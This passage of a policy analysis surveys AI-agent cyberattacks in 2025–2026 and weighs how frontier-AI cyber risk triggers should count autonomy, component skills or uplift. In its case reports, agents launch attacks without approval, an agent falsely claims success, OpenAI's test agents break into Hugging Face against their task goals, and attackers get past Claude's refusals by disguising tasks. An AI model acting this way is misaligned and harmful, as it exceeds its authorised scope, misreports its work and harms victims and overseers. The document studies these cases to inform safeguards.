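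*Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026) describes Hunt.io's second discovery, a framework called SecFlow that turned a person's short objectives into tasks for several agents. One agent claimed without good evidence that an attack had worked, and SecFlow kept assigning tasks based on that claim although more than 27 follow-up tests failed. The agents' written instructions required reproducible results before they accepted a finding, but that rule evidently didn't replace the kind of check GTG-1002's operator made by asking, "are you sure?"

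Even so, the campaign got into a district government's network in China and took 822 account records from it. A false report went uncorrected there and wasted effort, but it didn't ruin the operation. Hunt.io credits some steps in that intrusion to "the operator" and others to "the agent", so the operator may have made up for the framework's mistakes by hand.

### A six-hour theft with a person at the start

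Google's threat researchers reported a more automated case in September 2026. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) attributes it to a financially motivated group. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, the attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then assembled a framework from a coding chatbot, a prompt and written playbooks. The agents scanned, harvested credentials and solved problems without an operator.

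A person therefore got into the first victim, a stage that Claude handled for GTG-1002, and the agents did the rest. The thousands of credentials are also weak evidence of how hard the work was, since one badly protected machine can hold hundreds. IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* (2026) reports that Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous pipeline used against real targets.

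### Attacks that nobody approved

Google's position changed about ten weeks later. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports on a system called exploit_agent, whose operator wanted to attack French entertainment, media and educational websites. The system looked for flaws by comparing software before and after an update, then wrote attacks and launched them without anyone's approval, according to SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* (2026). "Fully automated" is a fair description if choosing the kind of victim doesn't count as part of the attack.

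A campaign in autumn 2026 needed even less from its operator. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge found that a Chinese-speaking hacker had used AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites, giving them instructions of fewer than 100 characters each. He estimated that the campaign cost about $5,000 in total and $50 for each successful breach, according to Albeu's *AI agents attacked more than 1,200 websites with just a few instructions*. Those figures imply about 100 successes, or 8 per cent of the sites, and Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) reports more than 100. GTG-1002's success rate was about 13 per cent, but its targets were probably harder and people checked the work.

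Unlike GTG-1002, this case has named victims who responded. The machinery maker Deere said it had taken corrective measures and had no evidence that anyone had reached sensitive information. The home appliance maker SharkNinja said the incident affected a separate website with only product support information. Reuters couldn't establish whether the hacker stole any data. The responses support Fagerland's claim that the agents got in, but suggest that some of the systems they reached held little of value.

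Agents that work alone can also do worse than their operators. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered the logs of a Chinese-speaking hacker who gave a DeepSeek agent one initial task in May 2026. The agent chose which software to attack, searched for exposed copies and found a vulnerable one, but couldn't get in. It then switched to other software and found three more vulnerable systems, but failed again because the settings it needed were missing. The same hacker, working by hand on other flaws, took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 more systems.

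That is the closest thing to a comparison between an agent alone and a skilled person, but the hacker attacked different flaws, some of which may have been easier to exploit. Still, picking a flaw that works is part of the job, and the agent did it badly. Unit 42 thinks the agent came close and would have succeeded against systems with weaker settings. When asked to share a file, the agent exposed the hacker's whole working directory to the internet, and nobody caught the mistake in time. That is how Unit 42 found the operation.

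In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with no human attacker directing them. OpenAI had given them a cybersecurity test, and according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they acted against the goals of the tasks it had assigned. METR's independent investigation found that roughly 700 agents took part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

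### Which cases a no-human trigger would catch

| Case | Chose the target | Linked the stages | Approved | Corrected errors | Result | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002 | The criminal's rules and Claude's scans | Claude, under direction | Unclear | Not reported | Potentially 17 or more organisations affected | Anthropic |
| GTG-1002 | Operators | Claude and the group's framework | Operators, at the main steps | Operators | A handful of intrusions | Anthropic |
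| GTG-20006 | A person, each time | Claude, under direction; automated workflows | The person directing Claude | Agents, for detected malware | Mail from at least eight organisations; 300,000 identity records | Anthropic; Microsoft on one method |
| Supply-chain theft | Probably the criminals | Mostly agents | Not reported | Not reported | Data from about 200 organisations; over 2,100 token sets | Anthropic |
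| Hong Kong server, June 2026 | Operators | Operators and agents | Unclear | Operators and agents | Systems in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan | Hunt.io |
| SecFlow | Operator | Framework and agents | Not reported | Nobody, for one false claim | A district government's network | Hunt.io |
| Six-hour credential theft | A person, for the first victim | Agents, after the break-in | Nobody after the start | Agents | Thousands of credentials | Google |
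| exploit_agent | Operator, by type of website | The system | Nobody | Not reported | Attacks on French websites | Google |
| 1,200 websites | Hacker, in short instructions | Agents | Nobody | Agents | Over 100 sites breached; theft not established | NorForge; partly the victims |
| DeepSeek agent | The agent | The agent | Nobody | The agent, by switching software | No break-in | Unit 42 |
| Hugging Face | The agents | The agents | Nobody | No person | Access to OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI; METR |

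A trigger that didn't allow any human involvement would cover only the Hugging Face incident, and only if setting the test doesn't count as involvement. A trigger that allowed a person to name a target or goal and then leave would also cover exploit_agent and the attack on 1,200 websites, if the published accounts are right. The DeepSeek agent would meet the condition on human involvement, but it didn't complete an attack.

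Neither version would cover GTG-2002, GTG-1002 or GTG-20006. Both would also exclude the six-hour theft, because a person made the first break-in, and probably both of Hunt.io's cases. Whether they would cover the supply-chain theft depends on what the criminals contributed beyond the AI's "nearly all of the work", which Anthropic hasn't disclosed. The functional reading would cover several of these cases, since it is based on how much of the attackers' labour the model took over.

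The missed cases include some of the most damaging. Anthropic says autonomy and harm are "separate axes", and that several of the most serious compromises in its September report came from operations where a person directed every step. GTG-20006 took the identity records of more than 300,000 people with an operator choosing each target, while nobody has shown that the agents sent after 1,200 websites stole anything.

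## Which unit of hazard the case supports

Anthropic's observation that autonomy and harm are separate axes weakens the case for any trigger based on autonomy alone, but it doesn't establish what developers should count instead. The candidates are still a whole operation that the model runs alone, a component skill, and uplift. Hardly anyone defends counting only one of them, because most developers mix them. The arguments for counting only one are therefore reconstructions from reasons that developers and researchers have given.

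### Counting only operations the model runs alone

The argument for counting nothing except unaided whole operations is about scale:

1. A cyber trigger should mark the point at which attackers can run far more operations than before.
2. While every operation needs a person, the supply of capable people limits how many operations there can be.
3. That limit disappears once a model can finish an operation without help.
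4. Evaluators can check whether a model has reached that point by setting it to work on a test network.
5. So a trigger should count only the whole operations that a model can complete alone.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, makes the scale argument in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). It argues that operators' expertise and availability limit attacks in which people take part, whereas a fully autonomous system could attack many targets at once without stopping.

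The forum describes unaided end-to-end attacks as only one of two core thresholds on which its members are converging. The other is significant help for people with little expertise. None of the six companies uses unaided attacks as its only threshold. California's SB 53 comes closest to doing so, because its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out cyberattacks that a person meaningfully oversees.

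GTG-1002's campaign most weakens the premise that the need for people limits the number of operations. Approvals took only a few minutes, so on the durations Anthropic published, one operator could supervise a couple of dozen tasks at once. If an operator goes from attacking one company a week to attacking 20, and still approves each attack, a threshold triggered only by unaided operations would not detect the increase.

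There are two good reasons to have a separate, higher level for unaided operations. First, GTG-1002's operators did more than approve Claude's work. Some of them questioned its findings, and people who can recognise a false finding are much scarcer than people who can type "continue". Second, even a light human role limits the scale of an operation. Vera might manage 20 companies a week, while the hacker who used agents against more than 1,200 websites in 2026 needed only a few short instructions. Neither reason justifies ignoring everything below that level, since an attacker like Vera might still harm many companies.

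Tests of whether a model can finish alone are also less clean than promised. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that smaller models dating back to late 2024 have completed some cyber ranges when they had orchestration layers and tools. The result therefore depends partly on who built the model's scaffolding. Success is also hard to interpret because ranges often have no defenders and, according to the Frontier Model Forum, companies have little agreement on what counts as good security.

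Waiting for full autonomy could also mean ignoring serious harm. IAPS describes one person who, in early 2026, reportedly ran a campaign against nine Mexican government organisations, using AI to automate parts of it, and took hundreds of millions of citizen records in under two months.

### Counting component skills

Another argument starts from the way GTG-1002 got Claude to cooperate:

1. Every operation is a series of tasks, and each task needs some skill.
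2. GTG-1002 gave Claude tasks that each looked legitimate on their own, and hid the wider purpose.
3. Claude therefore only had to supply the skills, because the group could supply the links between them.
4. Other groups could do the same with any model that has those skills.
5. So a trigger should count component skills.

Nobody seems to have made exactly this argument from the campaign, but triggers based on skills are common. OpenAI's High and Critical levels each include a condition that a model can meet by finding and exploiting flaws. The Frontier Model Forum reports that nearly every member treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major marker. Amazon's threshold combines a skill with uplift. A model reaches it by materially helping a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive security, find new, high-value flaws and automate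 their exploitation.

Skills are also convenient to measure. A developer can run a set of puzzles on every new model before release, without recruiting human participants or building a realistic company network.

It is hard to turn "other groups could do the same" into a trigger. Professional security testers scan servers, write attack code and try passwords for paying clients every day, and a coding agent that can read an error message and repair a program already has much of what it needs to help them. A trigger based on these skills, at the level GTG-1002 needed, would cover ordinary security work and most capable coding agents, so it would do little to help a developer decide which models need extra care.

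OpenAI set a high threshold when it wrote the zero-day condition for Critical. A model that can find unknown flaws in many hardened systems would be unusual, but GTG-1002's campaign falls well below that threshold because it relied on free tools and familiar techniques. A threshold low enough to include the campaign would also include a large part of the software industry. A level in between is hard to find because the skills involved were ordinary and the danger came from combining them. Guru and colleagues reach a similar view when they attribute the group's risk to orchestration. The premise that the group linked the steps itself is also doubtful, since Claude chose where to go next inside at least some networks.

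A better defence of the low bar is that a trigger need not lead to heavy restrictions. How broad a trigger can sensibly be depends on what it requires of the developer. Anthropic now sends higher-risk work that both attackers and defenders do through a verification programme, so that defenders can keep using its models. If a broad trigger required only something like that, false alarms would do fairly little harm. They would do a great deal if it required everything OpenAI demands at High.

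### Counting what people and the model achieve together

The remaining argument doesn't depend on how attackers divide the work:

1. A model adds to the hazard to the extent that attackers can do more with it than without it.
2. Attackers will divide the work between people and the model in whatever way suits them.
3. A measure of the model's own part will therefore miss some dangerous combinations.
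4. Evaluators can estimate the difference that the model makes, either to what people achieve or to what an attack costs them.
5. So a trigger should count uplift.

Google holds this position in practice, because its only cyber level since September 2025 is based on uplift. Microsoft's cyber levels also mostly describe help to people, and the Frontier Model Forum says almost all current thresholds focus on such help. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* supports the third premise by warning that AI could greatly boost human attackers before it automates their work, but it doesn't propose an alternative unit.

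An uplift trigger can capture Vera's move from attacking one company a week to attacking 20, whether she approves each attack or is asleep while it runs. The change is hard to quantify, but evaluators could run a controlled trial with and without the model or estimate what the attack costs.

### Google DeepMind's cost method

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind borrowed their method from the way economists measure inflation. A price index tracks the cost of a basket of goods, and theirs would track the cost of a basket of typical cyberattacks. A fall in that cost would show how much AI was helping attackers.

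Rodriguez and colleagues studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's records of security incidents, and chose seven kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. To find bottlenecks, they asked ten offensive-security experts at Google to estimate what it would take to repeat each phase of 13 famous attacks. Four of the 13 were state espionage, including the SolarWinds intrusion of 2020. The experts assumed that a Google specialist of median skill would do the work without AI tools. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the estimated days into money using a salary of $500,000, and called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10 per cent of the total resources.

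Weaponisation, which means preparing the malicious code, took 36 per cent of the cost on average, and reconnaissance took 19 per cent. The averages for all seven phases add up to about 100 per cent, so they can serve as a rough budget for one attack. If phase *i* has a share *s*ᵢ of the cost and a model removes a fraction *r*ᵢ of that phase's cost, the share of the original cost that remains is

Σ *s*ᵢ(1 − *r*ᵢ).

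If a model removes 90 per cent of the cost of weaponisation and helps with nothing else, the attack still costs 1 − 0.36 × 0.9, or about 68 per cent of the original price. If the model also cuts the cost of reconnaissance by 90 per cent, the price falls to about 50 per cent. It falls to 10 per cent only if the model removes 90 per cent of the cost of every phase. If people have to do a phase worth 10 per cent of the budget by hand, the price can never fall below 10 per cent, however good the model is at the rest.

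That arithmetic is the best reason to prefer cost as a unit. A model that works across the whole attack chain scores much higher than one that excels at a single skill, even if it doesn't work alone. The operators' time counts toward the remaining cost, whether they spend ten minutes approving an attack or three days correcting Claude's mistakes.

The method is unfinished, however. Rodriguez and colleagues planned to test models on the bottlenecks and combine the results into a "cost differential score", but they published only success rates and a chart of possible savings. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the Google model they tested, solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges. It succeeded 40 per cent of the time on tasks such as avoiding detection and about 6 per cent of the time on exploiting flaws. A 40 per cent success rate on avoiding detection doesn't make it 40 per cent cheaper, so the method still needs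 a way to convert success rates into savings.

The price estimates are also fragile. Only one or two experts initially priced each attack, and a second expert then commented on the cases that had only one. Including SolarWinds raises the average cost of the last phase, in which intruders carry out their objective, from $16,500 to $525,000, so the estimated cost of espionage depends heavily on whether that case is included.

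Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the AI models of early 2025 mainly helped attackers work faster and at a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities. A few months later, GTG-1002 seems to have gained much the same advantage from a different model, probably to a greater degree.

### Threat scenarios and bottlenecks

Developers can use this approach without a full price index. The Frontier Model Forum advises them to start with a severe outcome and write a detailed scenario of how it could happen, including the attacker, the flaws, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. Developers then identify the stages where AI would be necessary or a significant advantage, and test the model on those.

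For example, the scenario might be that Vera and two friends steal designs from 30 manufacturers in a month. Experts might judge that the bottleneck is finding a way around each company's network, since only Vera can do it and the gang can therefore work on only one victim at a time. The useful test is whether her friends can do this with the model but not with a search engine, and the model's score on cryptography puzzles would hardly matter.

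A bottleneck assessment, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) defines it, tests for specific capabilities that experts believe would remove such obstacles. For cyber, the forum's 2026 report suggests checking whether a model does any of five things significantly better than existing resources:

- helping to plan an attack;
- finding a new zero-day exploit, or helping to;
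- developing complex malware, or helping to;
- gaining higher privileges or moving through a network, or helping to;
- attacking a hardened target autonomously.

GTG-1002's campaign is evidence of planning and movement through networks. Anthropic reported no zero-days and little custom malware, and nobody has shown that the victims were hardened. The forum says developers should consider the five together, but that it is still unclear which combination of evidence would show that a model had crossed a threshold.

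The premise that evaluators can estimate uplift is most open to doubt here. Controlled trials are slow, and their volunteers differ from spies. Companies qualify uplift with words like "significant", "meaningful" and "material", which the forum admits leaves developers to use their own judgement. Companies also disagree about the baseline. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI measures uplift against what attackers could do with tools such as those available in 2021, whereas Amazon compares a model with other publicly available research and tools. The same model would show less uplift against Amazon's baseline, because that baseline rises as public tools improve.

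These are real problems, but a rough estimate is often enough. Suppose experts believe that Vera's gang would need between five and twenty weeks to do by hand what they can do in one week with the model. The uplift is between five and twenty times. That uncertainty doesn't matter if the trigger is three times, but if it is ten, the developer needs a better estimate or a policy for cases it can't rule out. The rival units also require judgement, since somebody has to decide what counts as "hardened" and how hard the puzzles should be.

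### A skilled attacker with money

Anthropic describes GTG-1002 as "well-resourced" and "professionally coordinated". This is a problem for anyone who uses the campaign to argue for an uplift trigger, which assumes that hazard depends on the difference a model makes. If the group could have broken into the same organisations with its own staff, the model added little, and that assumption would count against treating the campaign as evidence of a hazard at all.

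The difficulty is greatest for triggers about novices. GTG-1002 could already build a framework, hide its traffic and invent a convincing cover story, so the campaign doesn't show what a beginner could have done with Claude. A trial with beginners would also have revealed little about what Claude did for GTG-1002.

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that frameworks mostly leave out highly skilled, well-funded attackers. It suggests that such groups may get less immediate value from AI and pay more attention to international norms, but adds that they could do great harm. Of the cyber thresholds the forum lists, only Microsoft's Critical level explicitly covers such attackers. It applies if a model lets a well-resourced expert develop and carry out "novel and effective strategies against hardened targets". GTG-1002 would probably not have met it, because its techniques were old and its victims'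 defences are unknown.

An uplift trigger can answer most of this objection if it counts cost or throughput as well as new abilities. Even a rich attacker has a budget. If an intrusion that used to take ten people now takes one, the other nine can work on something else, and the group can attack more organisations or spend longer on the difficult ones. Whether GTG-1002 gained in this way depends on whether labour was limiting it before, and Anthropic hasn't reported that. The campaign suggests that the definition of uplift should include skilled attackers, but it doesn't show how much uplift this group received.

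The forum leaves open whether developers should worry more about small gains spread over many novices or a large gain for a single attacker. GTG-1002 doesn't fit either description well, because it was one attacker that apparently gained the ability to work on many targets. A cost measure can cover all three cases, as long as the developer also estimates how many attackers would use the model.

### How much one campaign can show

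One could object that a single campaign is too weak a basis for these conclusions. Almost everything known about it comes from one company, few of the intrusions succeeded, the harm was far below what developers call severe, and nobody knows what the group would have achieved without AI.

Relying on one company's account is less of a problem for the argument against counting only unaided operations than for the 80 to 90 per cent figure. One real intrusion in which a model did most of the hands-on steps and people did the rest, whatever the exact percentage, is enough to show that attackers can use a model this way before it can do everything alone. Anthropic was in a good position to observe such an intrusion. If its account turned out to be badly wrong, the later cases, some of them from other companies, would still support the argument.

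The low success rate affects how large the uplift was, which can be estimated from the cost of a successful intrusion, meaning the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. Suppose, with invented prices, that an attempt by hand costs $100,000 and succeeds 40 per cent of the time, so each success costs $250,000. With Claude, an attempt costs $10,000 but only four in 30 succeed, so each success costs $75,000. Attempts are then ten times cheaper, but successes are only about three times cheaper. GTG-1002's real figures are unknown, but counting the labour saved without the failures will overstate the uplift.

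The modest harm in this case is a good reason not to lower a severity bar because of it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues more generally for staying calm, because small-scale misuse will probably happen and be noticed before large-scale misuse, and a company can withdraw a model that people reach only through its servers. The campaign partly supports this, since Anthropic caught it within weeks. But the group may already have passed its access to other teams, and no company can withdraw a model once anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make it work. The size of the harm is relevant to where the bar should be, but it is little help with the separate decision of what a trigger should count.

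The missing comparison is the most serious weakness, and it weakens the uplift argument most, because uplift is the only unit that requires a comparison. The case is much stronger evidence against waiting for a model that works alone than for any particular amount of uplift. A developer that accepted the argument for an uplift trigger would still have to take its own measurements to apply one.

### Triggers that combine the units

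Developers can avoid choosing a single unit by writing several conditions and letting any of them suffice, as OpenAI did for its High level. This protects against a bad guess about which unit matters, but the easiest condition tends to decide the outcome. An agent that breaks into a hardened network will usually have to find and exploit a flaw, unless it gets in with a stolen password, so it will tend to meet the condition about flaws first. The condition about whole operations will seldom matter. Such a trigger behaves much like one based on component skills, and raises the same problem of where to set the threshold.

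Suppose a developer had rated a model like Claude High under OpenAI's version, which was in force in September 2025. The developer would have had to protect the model against theft, put safeguards against misuse in place before release, and put safeguards against misalignment in place before large-scale use inside the company. To show that malicious users couldn't cause severe harm, it might have argued that the model's refusals hold up, that monitoring catches attackers in time, or that only trusted people have access.

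GTG-1002 got past Claude's refusals, and monitoring caught the group only after the attacks had begun. By OpenAI's standard, the monitoring could still count as a success because the campaign fell far short of severe harm. A High rating might therefore have required a lot of work from the developer without requiring it to prevent this campaign.

The rating could have affected other companies. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a High model without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm this rigorously, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. If a developer's trigger misses a dangerous model, a competitor can therefore have grounds to relax its own safeguards.

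The alternative is separate levels for assisted and unassisted operations. OpenAI moved towards this in May 2026, when it placed uplift to small organisations in Tier 2 and included operations "without human intervention" among its examples for Tier 3. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)* makes the same distinction between uplift risk, where AI assists human attackers, and autonomy risk, where agents attack on their own.

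Separate levels make sense because the two kinds of operation call for different precautions. A model that helps attackers is dangerous in the hands of a malicious customer, so the developer needs to know its customers, watch for suspicious work and connect activity across accounts. A model that can run a whole operation alone carries the same risk, but it could also attack on its own initiative, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. To guard against that, the developer needs strong containment during testing and limits on what the model can reach. A single level for both would impose either containment too early or some of the monitoring too late.

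A version of this arrangement existed when Anthropic detected the campaign. The February 2025 edition of Google's framework kept autonomy and assistance apart, and its assistance level required a tenfold cut in the cost of high-impact attacks. Graham estimated that one operator could do the work of ten, which is a tenfold saving in labour. That estimate was preliminary, though, and the cost of building the group's framework and of the failed attacks would reduce the saving. It is also doubtful that these attacks were "high-impact" in Google's sense. Still, Google's assistance level came closer than any other existing trigger to describing what GTG-1002 did, and Google dropped it before the public knew of the campaign.

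If a developer had applied each kind of trigger to a model like Claude that September, the results would have been roughly as follows:

| What the trigger counts | Would the campaign have met it? | What the developer would have had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Whole operations the model runs alone | Not shown | Nothing new |
| Ordinary component skills | Yes | Add safeguards to most capable coding models, probably long before September |
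| Zero-days in many hardened systems | No | Nothing new |
| A tenfold cut in the cost of high-impact attacks | Possibly, on a rough estimate | Plan mitigations and tighten security around the model |
| Whole operations or useful flaws, either being enough | Probably, because of the flaws | Put misuse safeguards and protection against theft in place before release |
| Assisted and unassisted operations, at separate levels | Assisted level possibly; unassisted level not shown | Act against malicious customers, with no extra containment yet |

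Separate levels fit the campaign best, provided that the assisted level covers skilled attackers as well as novices and has a threshold below catastrophic harm. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post from the research organisation GovAI, welcomes Google's new lower levels for significant harm and recommends that other companies consider something similar. Google has yet to add a cyber version, where a campaign like GTG-1002's would belong.

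Even that design would have helped in September 2025 only if the developer had tested for assisted operations before the model went on sale. That test would have needed experienced intruders working with the model and a comparison group working without it. Testing the model on puzzles, or alone on a test network, would not have been enough.
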